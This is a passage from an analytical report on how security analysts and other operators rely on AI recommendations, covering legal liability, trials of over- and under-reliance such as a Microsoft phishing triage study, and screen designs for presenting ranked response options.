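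Relying on someone else's assessment is a weak defence too. In 2021 a security contractor passed several alerts to the US printing company R.R. Donnelley. According to the SEC, the company did not take the infected machines offline or investigate for itself until another company warned it, partly because it relied on the contractor. R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million in 2024 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The case is a poor guide to US law, however, because part of it treated cybersecurity as a matter of "internal accounting controls", a theory that a federal judge rejected a month later in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds.

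Following a wrong recommendation can also lead to penalties. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had followed, searched or ejected customers because of false facial recognition matches. It also alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy or properly trained staff about false matches. The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC acted against Rite Aid, not the technology's suppliers.

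An employer in the EU can't easily avoid liability by blaming its operator. In April 2024, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-741/21 that an organisation doesn't escape liability for a GDPR violation merely because an employee disobeyed instructions. Under NIS2, managers must also approve and oversee security measures, and they can be liable for failures. Individuals face the greatest legal risk when they hide an incident. In 2022, a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an investigation and concealing a 2016 breach, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

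Recovering the loss from the supplier is harder because contracts often cap what a security supplier has to pay. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike after a faulty update to its security software disrupted flights in July 2024, and CrowdStrike pointed to such a cap. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta's claim of gross negligence to proceed, without deciding whether it would succeed. A customer suing over ranked advice would face a further problem because its own operator chose the response.

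The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps injured people more than businesses. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective system led hospital staff to shut down a server and a patient was harmed as a result, the patient could claim against the system's maker without proving negligence. The hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

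Courts still have to decide how much weight a recommendation carries when an organisation is accused of negligence. If the hospital's operator rejects isolation, rated 0.90, and the thief gets away, an opponent will first ask for the saved list. If the operator follows the list and isolation harms a patient, the hospital will want to cite the same 0.90 in its defence. It could cite the figure much more confidently if it had checked it against past incidents, but few organisations have the data to do that. Cautious managers may therefore press operators to follow the top option because it is easier to defend afterwards, even when the operator has good reason to choose another.

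## How operators act on AI recommendations

Managers can tell operators to follow or question the system, but operators still decide case by case how much weight to give its advice. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people had a system's help to judge emails, triage tickets, search luggage X-rays or run a simulated chemical plant. None of these people chose from a ranked list of responses to a security incident.

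### Wrong advice and missing advice

Acting on bad advice is usually called an error of commission, and missing something the system didn't flag is called an error of omission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). At the hospital, an operator who isolated a healthy server because isolation tops the list would make an error of commission. Suppose instead that the thief's login session stays active after the account is disabled, and the list doesn't include ending open sessions. An operator who disables the account and moves on has made an error of omission.

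Researchers who study alarm systems measure compliance and reliance. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, define compliance as how far operators respond to an alarm, and reliance as how far they act as if nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. Frequent false alarms can reduce compliance (the cry-wolf effect). A system that rarely misses a threat can increase reliance, because operators get out of the habit of checking. When real threats are rare, the same system can reduce compliance and increase reliance.

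Neither kind of error proves over-reliance, since the operator may have had no way to know better. If advice is right 95% of the time and checking it takes 20 minutes, an operator who accepts it without checking will sometimes be wrong but may still be making the best use of their time. To tell over-reliance from reasonable deference, a researcher needs to know how well operators perform without the advice and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A trial at Microsoft measured how well operators perform without the advice.

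### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that judges suspicious emails reported by a company's employees. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
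- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The "Blind" group (59) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

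Each queue contained 23 emails with correct verdicts, one attack marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious". Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Those rates match each queue exactly (four of five and 19 of 20).

| Agent's verdict | Emails per queue | Analysts wrong, with AI verdicts | Analysts wrong, without AI | Significant difference? |
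|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 4 | 12% | 18% | No |
| "Malicious", false | 1 | 54% | 48% | No |
| "Not malicious", correct | 19 | 14% | 35% | Yes |
| "Not malicious", false | 1 | 46% | 17% | Yes |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict on attacks missed 46% of them, while unaided analysts in the control group missed 17%. The unaided analysts caught most of the attacks, so the evidence was available, and many of the extra misses fit the definition of over-reliance.

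False "malicious" verdicts did not significantly change analysts' error rate. Bono concludes that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's warnings, and adds that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. The conclusion is plausible but not firmly established, because each analyst saw only one false warning and the control group got about half of those emails wrong anyway. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a 13-point fall in the error rate to a 25-point rise.

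The order of the emails may also explain part of the gap on missed attacks. The attack with the false verdict was always among the last 20 emails in the Aware group's queue, when analysts may have been tired or expecting harmless ones, but could be anywhere in the control group's queue. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its error rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono reports these errors only for the other two groups.

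### When deference pays

The correct verdicts helped on many more emails than the false ones harmed. Bono doesn't weigh the benefit against the harm, but the published percentages allow a rough calculation. The Aware group did 21 percentage points better on the 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, or about four more correct judgments per queue. It did 29 points worse on the single attack marked "not malicious", or an average of 0.29 more missed attacks per queue. Deferring to these verdicts therefore did more good than harm unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

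This break-even point is imprecise. Given chance variation in the 29-point figure alone, it could be anywhere from about 9 to 32. The calculation also leaves out the small differences on emails marked "malicious". If those differences are real, the Aware group missed only 0.05 more attacks per queue overall, and the break-even point is nearly 80.

The same percentages can be used to compare three ways of handling the 20 emails that the agent called "not malicious". Costs are in units of one false alarm:

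| Approach | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without AI | 6.7 | 0.17 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| See the verdict, then judge | 2.7 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Accept every verdict | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

Whether analysts deferred too much or too little depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. Accepting every verdict works best if a miss is less than about five times as bad. The trial gave analysts four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email, so by that scoring even the Aware group deferred too little. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the Aware group's mixture of trust and checking does best, and at 20 times the analysts would have done better without the verdicts.

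It is hard to say how much worse a missed phishing email is than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes a few minutes and may delay a legitimate email. A successful phishing attack can do far more than 14 times as much harm, but most missed phishing emails don't lead to one, and here an employee had already been suspicious enough to report the message.

The break-even point also depends on the agent's reliability. If one "not malicious" verdict in 100 were wrong, instead of one in 20, it would rise from 14 to about 72, assuming analysts deferred just as much. An analyst can therefore over-rely on a particular verdict while following a sensible general policy. The remedy in that case is to make wrong verdicts easier to spot, because telling analysts to trust the agent less would also bring back the false alarms.

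Microsoft's product goes further than the Aware group did by closing emails that the agent judges "not malicious", so analysts never see them. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the attacks with false verdicts, and they can't catch any that the product hides. They spent about 36 minutes per queue reviewing the 20 emails, or a little over an hour for each attack caught. Some organisations would accept an hour of review per attack caught, but few would accept the five or six hours it would take if one verdict in 100 were wrong.

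Microsoft sells the agent and ran the trial, which measured verdicts rather than choices among responses. An analyst judging an email can open it and look for a fake link. The hospital's operator may have less evidence to check the number on the screen against, because inspecting the server won't show whether isolating it will stop the thief.

### Experts and stand-ins

Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is among professionals. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of AI-assisted analysis and counted nine that found the bias and four that didn't. Most of the studies that found strong evidence of it used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts a task unrelated to their jobs. When experts did their usual kind of work, the evidence was much weaker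 or absent. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the AI carefully.

The review covers only nine studies, and its breakdown of them adds up to ten. The Microsoft trial also fits the review's findings poorly, because professional analysts doing a familiar task still deferred to false reassurance. But their incentives were closer to a crowd worker's, since they earned between $35 and $85 for a good-faith attempt, depending on speed and accuracy, and weren't protecting their own employer. An analyst who has to explain a missed attack to colleagues may check more.

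The evidence is mixed on how time pressure, an obvious concern in a SOC, affects people's dependence on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time limits increased it and another in which they reduced it. Effort has a clearer effect. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and corrected them less often when a correction took extra work. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. At the hospital, isolating the server requires a call to the clinical manager but disabling the account doesn't, so a tired operator may settle for disabling the account.

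Practitioners worry about over-reliance. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations who had used language models. The interviewees blamed the tools' shortcomings less on the models than on their SOCs' lack of readiness and on human factors that drive over-reliance. They expected that as they delegated more, missed attacks would become a bigger problem than false alarms, the usual complaint in SOCs. The interviews record opinions rather than error rates, but they point to the same danger as the Microsoft trial.

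### A year inside a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations center. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts and built an AI "Companion" that investigated alerts and drafted reports, each with a verdict and a recommended action. It could look up information but couldn't change any system. During the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets.

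The analysts kept some or all of the AI draft's text on 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. On the 34 tickets where they didn't keep the recommendation, they removed the recommended action without replacing it. Measuring reliance by how much AI text ended up in the final report would have greatly overestimated how often analysts followed the AI's judgement.

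The published counts also make it possible to work out which verdicts the analysts changed:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less serious. Many of these changes were probably right. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that they closed as benign came from one rule, which fires when a device connects through a common tunnelling service. Students at this university set up such tunnels all the time, but the Companion had no access to that information. In one of the seven outright conflicts, the Companion clearly made a mistake by treating malware named in an alert's reference link as malware found on the machine.

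Banstola and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since the analysts clearly read the drafts and disagreed with them. The analysts also caught an invented web address, though only because one of them asked where it had come from. But they accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts. These may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently re-examined the tickets, so the study can't show whether the analysts missed an attack. That gap matters because false reassurance misled analysts in the Microsoft trial.

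The study has other limits. Analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. Managers had picked analysts with at least six months' experience, partly so that they would notice errors. The Companion also had no official approval, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts might trust it more if it were approved.

### Airport screeners and rare targets

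In physical security experiments, researchers can plant threats and count how many of them people miss. In a 2022 study, Huegli and colleagues had 100 professional airport screeners look for bombs, guns and knives hidden in electronic devices. Some screeners had help from software that marked possible explosives on the X-ray image. The software flagged 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images.

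About 4% of the images contained a bomb, so only about one alarm in four was real. About 99% of the images without an alarm contained no explosives. When the devices lay in separate trays, the software helped screeners find more bombs. When the devices stayed inside packed bags, screeners ignored many of the alarms. They missed many of the bombs the software had flagged and most of the bombs it hadn't.

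Huegli and colleagues attribute screeners' misses of unflagged bombs to over-reliance. That may be only part of the explanation, because a bomb inside a laptop inside a full bag is hard to see with or without software. A later experiment, reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), supports this doubt. The software again flagged 75% of bombs, but screeners found at least 90% of all bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of those the software missed. Operators seem much better able to make up for a system's omissions when they can recognise the threat themselves.

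The 2025 experiment, with 112 screeners, mainly tested misplaced alarms, where the software marked a harmless object in a bag that had a knife elsewhere in it. Screeners who got such alarms missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives than those whose false alarms fell only on harmless bags. They did worse even though they recognised many of the misplaced alarms as wrong. A SOC could have the same problem if a system offers a good list of responses to a noisy malware infection while someone quietly copies files from another server.

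Screeners in every group rated their trust at about 3 out of 7, although the groups responded differently to wrong alarms. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly distinguish the trust people report from how they act.

Some missed targets have nothing to do with AI. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Wooy and colleagues, 2018) is about people who monitor alarms and cameras at guarded sites, but its 58 participants did a general search task. Each had 1,000 trials, and the last one always contained a target. When it was the only target, one person in 14 found it. Even when half of all trials contained a target, participants found about half of the targets and leaned strongly towards answering "no target".

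Some of the results are odd. Nobody found the last target in the group where targets appeared in one trial in ten, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Still, the results suggest that the AI may not be to blame for every missed intruder, since people who rarely see a real threat may miss it even without the AI. A fair test of the system therefore needs a comparison group that works without it.

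### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

The study closest to response advice comes from industrial process control. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, put 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an ordinary alarm system. Another had alarm prioritisation, which filters out less important alarms, and procedures on paper. A third had the same prioritisation with procedures on screen. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI system that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

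Each participant faced three faults. In the moderate one, the main nitrogen supply failed and a slow backup had to take over. In the hardest, the reactor threatened to overheat during a flood of alarms, and the operator had to keep it under control for 18 minutes while a colleague fixed the cooling. A statistical model fitted to the results gave these chances of success:

| Support | Moderate scenario | Hardest scenario |
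|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Alarm prioritisation, paper procedures | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Prioritisation, on-screen procedures | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Prioritisation, on-screen procedures and AI | 0.91 | 0.31 |

In the moderate scenario, the group with AI had the best chance of success and reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the hardest scenario, the AI group did worse than the group with only alarm prioritisation and paper procedures. Amazu and colleagues suggest the scenario was too complex for the AI or the tool needs more work, and they caution against over-relying on such systems.

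The reversal may not be real. With just over 20 people in each group, the gap between 0.52 and 0.31 could easily be chance, and the switch from paper to screens accounts for most of it. In a second model in the same paper, the AI group does better in the hardest scenario, at 0.45 against 0.38. This is only weak evidence against the reversal, because the model has a single number for the effect of extra support, which largely builds in the assumption that more support helps in every scenario.

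In the experiment, the AI clearly sped people up on a fault with a known fix, but there was no sign that it helped once many alarms were arriving at the same time. Results from routine incidents are therefore a poor guide to emergencies of that kind, which is when a SOC would most want good advice. The participants were also novices, and experienced plant operators might have used the advice differently.

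### Good advice ignored

People sometimes reject good advice from an AI, though most of the concern is that they will follow AI advice too readily. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. In its own question-answering experiment, people missed a chance to benefit from the AI in 3.9% of cases and let it mislead them in 1.7%.

In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts dismissed 12% of the attacks that it had correctly called malicious. Each queue contained four such emails, so analysts missed an average of 0.48 of them per queue, slightly more than the 0.46 attacks they missed after a false "not malicious" verdict. The control group missed even more of those four, so the verdicts didn't cause these misses. If analysts had accepted every warning, they would have avoided all of these misses but raised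 one false alarm per queue.

The airport screeners who ignored correct bomb alarms made the same mistake with more at stake. In an earlier experiment with 122 screeners, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found that compliance depended on the share of alarms that were correct. Responding this way is sensible for most warnings, but it is dangerous when one missed threat does far more harm than many needless searches. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm for a further search, whatever the screener thinks.

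### Dependence and loss of skill

Operators who rely on a system long enough may lose the ability to work without it, but none of these security studies measured that. The nearest evidence comes from the university SOC. In the last four weeks of the fieldwork, the Companion handled 48% of all tickets, and three analysts asked when it would be back whenever it was down for maintenance. One told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

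That is dependence, which isn't the same as lost skill. The same analyst also felt the tool took over boring steps and left more time for analysis. However, research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people who did knowledge work with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. This matters particularly at the university, where most analysts are students who stay for a year or two and learn the job by working tickets. The six who used the Companion already had at least six months of practice by hand. A new analyst who starts with the tool may never get that practice, and would then struggle to notice when one of its "benign" verdicts is wrong.

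## Ways of presenting options and their effects

Presenting the same advice differently on screen can change an operator's decision. Most experiments on this took place outside security. Some tested fingerprint examiners or eye specialists on their usual kind of work, but many tested crowd workers on tasks such as labelling photos.

### The order of the list

People tend to favour the first item on a list even when the order is random. This tendency may be stronger if they believe software has put the best option first.

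The best test comes from police work, where software compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints, and an examiner decides whether any match. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) put altered lists into the normal workload of 23 examiners who didn't know about the study. For each of 160 crime-scene prints, the researchers placed the true match at or near the top of some lists, at or near the bottom of others, and left it out of the rest.

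The position of the true match in the list affected how often examiners missed it, especially when they made the comparison quickly. Examiners more often chose wrong matches from the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Changing the software's similarity scores had no clear effect on how often they missed the true match.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that one police fingerprint service is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list, but it calls for more research first. Shuffling makes sense for fingerprints because an examiner can compare each candidate with the original. The hospital's operator can't tell by looking at "isolate the server" whether it will stop the thief, so shuffling would remove information the operator can't get any other way.

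Sorting the options by expected cost is a better remedy than shuffling them. Suppose an operator always picks the first option, and an unstopped attack would cause a loss of 100. The hospital's original list, sorted by the chance of stopping the attack, leads this operator to isolate the server, at an expected cost of 43. Shuffling the list would reduce the expected cost to 26.8 on average, and sorting it by expected cost would reduce it to 12.5, because the operator would disable the account instead.

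### Numbers and words

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people recruited online to compare a photo of a robber with three similar faces. The researchers randomly assigned the faces "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average, the middle one 3.58 and the lowest 3.20.

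However, the scores didn't affect the final choice. Of the 110 participants who identified one of the faces as the robber, about a third chose each face. The highest score always appeared on the first face, so the effect on the ratings may come partly from position. Both studies suggest that a number has limited influence when people can compare the items directly. An operator who can't check a response probability this way may depend on it more.

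Designers could replace the numbers with words such as "likely", but people read these words very differently. In the early 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. US intelligence agencies now assign ranges to such terms, including 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely".

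On that scale, isolating the server would be "very likely" to stop the attack and disabling the account "likely". Even defined words can hide differences that affect the ranking. With a possible loss of 1,000, raising the estimate for disabling the account from 0.75 to 0.79 would put it ahead of isolation, but the screen would show "likely" either way. But a number such as 0.75 looks equally precise whether it comes from 20 past cases or 2,000.

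### Ranges and similar past cases

A count of similar cases shows how much evidence supports an estimated success rate. Suppose isolation stopped the attack in 9 of 10 similar cases, and disabling the account did so in 15 of 20. A standard 95% range for the true success rate runs from about 0.60 to 0.98 for isolation and from 0.53 to 0.89 for disabling the account. These ranges overlap so much that the operator shouldn't rely on the ranking. If isolation had worked in 90 of 100 cases, its range would be narrower, from 0.83 to 0.94.

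Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, cite research in which showing people frequencies helped them judge when to trust an AI. They suggest adding a frequency display to their tool for investigating alerts but haven't tested one.

The range covers only chance variation, not the bias that arises if operators isolated servers mainly in severe attacks. The operator should therefore be able to open the past cases and see how similar they are to the current attack. Checking them takes time, and a wide range may lead an operator to wait while the attack spreads.

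### Explanations

An explanation helps if it lets the operator spot wrong advice, but it can make wrong advice more convincing. In Microsoft's phishing trial, for example, the planted errors came with plausible explanations.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by language models. Of the participants who saw only the AI's prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral explanations, and lower with explanations written to be mildly or extremely persuasive. Persuasive explanations therefore seem to make it harder for people to improve on the AI.

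Specialists can also do worse when an AI gives them more information. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, optometrists agreed with a reference diagnosis 81% of the time without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw its segmentation, an image that divides the eye scan into parts. The drop from 81% to 75% is uncertain because it is not statistically significant when three cases of one condition are excluded. The AI's output was ambiguous in the cases studied, so the result shows the risk when an AI is unsure, not its effect on routine work.

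A useful explanation would give the hospital's operator something to check, which "This behaviour is consistent with credential theft" does not. An explanation such as "The account logged in from a new country at 02:10, but the doctor's badge was used in the hospital at 02:05" refers to two records that the operator can check, and the screen can link to both.

### The operator's own judgment first

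An operator who sees the AI's advice first may interpret the evidence in light of it. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with product reviews. An AI summary influenced people's opinions more when they read it before the customer reviews than when they read it afterwards, while the customer reviews had the same influence in either order. Reading product reviews is very different from security work, but the result is a reason to show operators the logs before the ranked options.

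Designers can also ask the operator to choose a response before the list appears. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues cite research in which delaying the advice reduced over-reliance but could also lead people, particularly experienced analysts who distrust AI, to ignore good advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a similar pattern among doctors. Those who saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses gave more diagnoses that matched it, but senior doctors and those who distrusted AI were more reluctant to accept its suggestions.

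A good list also helps more than asking people to think harder. In a randomised medical experiment, *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, some participants got only a prompt to list alternative diagnoses, and 69% of their lists included the correct one. This rose to 89% with a checklist that contained the correct diagnosis. With a checklist that omitted it, the figure was 66%, not significantly different from the prompt alone. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a checklist helps if it contains the correct diagnosis more than about one time in eight. But they measure only whether participants thought of the correct diagnosis, not whether they finally chose it.

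A middle course is to combine the person's judgment with the AI's. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person first proposes a set of possible answers. The AI then merges that set with its own, under limits meant to avoid leaving the person worse off than they would be without help.

At the hospital, choosing first might take operators only a few seconds once they have read the logs, and it would also record what they choose without advice. Even a short delay may do too much harm during a fast ransomware attack, so the hospital could reserve this step for slower incidents.

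### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach shows the evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the conclusion to the operator. ContextBuddy does this for network alerts. It learns which kinds of data, such as packet counts or connection times, were useful in earlier investigations and selects the relevant ones for a new alert. It then shows how strongly each item counts for or against each type of attack.

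Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each participant classified four alerts with each of three screens:

| Screen | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only the data ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| ContextBuddy's selection, which the user could change | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

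The AI alone got 75.0% right, so people with the selected data did better than both the AI and people with all the data. All three screens showed evidence for and against each type of attack, so the gain came from having less data to read. No screen recommended an answer, so the study didn't test whether leaving out the recommendation helps.

Participants got 11 more of the 52 answers right with the selected data, but seven of those 11 were on harmless alerts that a classifier had mistaken for attacks. The comparison included only two such alerts, so a different pair might have produced a much smaller gain. The third screen's poor result may be due to tiredness, since participants always used it last.

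### An unranked set of acceptable options

The screen could instead show a set of acceptable options in no particular order. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual conformal method for building such sets. At the hospital, it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 past incidents that the model didn't train on, and have experts name the right response to each.
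2. For each incident, subtract the probability the model gave that response from 1. A high score means that the model rated the right response poorly.
3. Sort the scores and, for a 90% target, use the 90th lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. In a new incident, show every response with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a model probability of at least 0.30.

If the model assigns 0.60 to disabling the account, 0.35 to isolating the server and 0.05 to watching, the operator sees only the first two options. These numbers are the model's estimates of which response experts would choose, not outcome probabilities.

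If new incidents resemble the old ones, the set will include the experts' choice at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every type of incident. This doesn't mean either response has a 90% chance of stopping the attack.

Researchers haven't settled how a person should choose from the set. An operator can use a calibrated outcome probability directly to calculate expected cost, but a set doesn't show which member is better. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that sets suit cautious people who want the least bad worst case, which may not be what the hospital needs. With a possible loss of 1,000, the worst case costs 1,005 after disabling the account and 1,040 after isolating the server, so a cautious operator would disable the account. But isolating the server has the lower expected cost, at 70 against 80. Another operator might pick the more familiar option, or investigate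 further because the set gives no single answer.

Experiments with crowd workers give mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people labelled photos, emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. Some saw a fixed list of three answers and others saw a conformal set. The two were about equally likely to contain the right answer, and neither was ranked. People with conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks (59% against 55% on emotions, for example), probably because the set often shrank to one answer when the model's confidence was high. They were not consistently faster, and on two of the tasks the model alone was more accurate than people with its help.

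*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared prediction sets with the model's single best guess and with a ranked top ten that showed scores. The 599 participants chose among 1,000 possible labels. On easy photos that the researchers had distorted, accuracy was about 90% with the single guess, 86% with the top ten and 80% with sets. Sets did best on hard distorted photos. On undistorted photos, large sets tended to lower accuracy, and when people shown a set answered wrongly, the set contained the right answer 60% of the time.

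Designers must also decide whether to let people choose something outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested this with 2,751 crowd workers, and those who had to choose from the set did consistently better than those who could answer "Other". But the participants were labelling everyday photos, about which they had no private knowledge. Security operators often have such knowledge, like the university analysts who knew that students routinely set up tunnels.

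### Narrowed choices in a wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested forced choice over a series of actions. In the game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares, and the player puts out one burning square per turn. 1,600 crowd workers each played ten games.

An AI trained on the game scored every burning square, and the system rescaled the scores from 0 to 1. Players could choose only squares that scored within a set margin of the best one. A margin of 1 allowed every burning square, and a margin of 0 would leave essentially only the AI's choice. Results were best with a margin of about 0.1.

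With that margin, players did 29.65% better than people alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The measure was based on how many squares caught fire, so the results convert roughly as follows:

| Who chose | Squares lost for every 100 lost by people alone |
|---|---|
| People alone | 100 |
| AI alone | 72 |
| People, from the AI's narrowed choices | 70 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the AI. Some of the small gain over the AI may come from how the result was selected, because the researchers tried margins ranging from almost no choice to complete freedom and reported the one that worked best. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task. Still, players benefited without having to work out when to trust the AI, which analysts struggled to do in the Microsoft trial.

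The hospital could apply the same rule to expected costs, rescaled so that the cheapest option scores 1 and the most expensive scores 0. With a possible loss of 100, disabling the account scores 1, watching 0.59 and isolation 0, so a margin of 0.1 leaves only disabling the account. With a loss of 1,000, isolation scores 1 and disabling the account 0.94, so the operator can choose between them. If someone had entered 100 when the true loss was 1,000, the screen would block isolation, the best response. The hospital would need to let operators override the rule, even though similar freedom lowered accuracy with photos.

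### The hospital's screen under each design

With a possible loss of 100, the operator might see the following. None of the people tested were working SOC analysts.

| Design | What the operator sees | Who took part in the closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| List sorted by expected cost | 1. Disable the account; 2. Keep watching; 3. Isolate the server | Working fingerprint examiners |
| Numerical scores | Isolate: 0.90; disable: 0.75; watch: 0.20 | People recruited online, comparing faces |
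| Similar past cases | Isolate: worked in 9 of 10; disable: worked in 15 of 20 | Users of AI advice in research outside ContextBuddy |
| Checkable explanation | Login from a new country at 02:10; doctor's badge used in the hospital at 02:05 | Specialist optometrists |
| Own judgment first | The logs and "What would you do?", followed by the list | People reading product reviews |
| Evidence for and against | For a stolen password: new country, 400 files opened. Against: correct password, no failed logins | 13 people, 12 new to intrusion detection |
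| Unranked set | Acceptable: disable the account, isolate the server | Crowd workers labelling photos and text |
| Narrowed choice | Only "Disable the account" is available | Crowd workers playing a game |

A designer can combine most of these presentations, and any of them can also mark which options need approval. But asking for the operator's judgment first could conflict with narrowing the options. If the operator picks isolation and the next screen offers only disabling the account, the operator may have information that the system lacks. The screen should then show both options and ask for a reason, because blocking isolation would discard the operator's judgment.

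## Testing the operator and the system together

To find out which of these screens helps, researchers would have to watch operators use them on incidents where the best response is known. Most published tests examine the system alone, or measure how fast the operator responds without checking what happened to the attack.

### Scoring a ranked list

Precision among the top *k* items measures how far a system's first *k* choices match the *k* that experts would put first:

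precision at *k* = (items in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

If seven of a system's top ten incidents are also in the experts' top ten, its precision at ten is 70%. This measure suits long queues. On the hospital's three-option list, precision at three is always 100%, and precision at one is zero whether the system's first option is the experts' second choice or their third.

Regret is the extra loss from the chosen response compared with the best one:

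regret = expected cost of the chosen response − expected cost of the best response

With a possible loss of 1,000, isolating the hospital's server has an expected cost of 70, disabling the account 80 and watching 241. Disabling the account therefore has a regret of 10, and watching has a regret of 171. Both would be equally wrong under precision at one.

Regret is much harder to measure because it depends on how untried responses would have turned out. Researchers also have to judge each choice by the evidence available at the time.

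### Agreement with analysts and expert ratings

Microsoft's 2024 action recommender scored 0.99 on agreement with past analysts, but that score doesn't show whether those analysts chose well. Although experts who rate each case afresh don't face the analysts' time pressure or limited permissions, their ratings are still only opinions about what should work.

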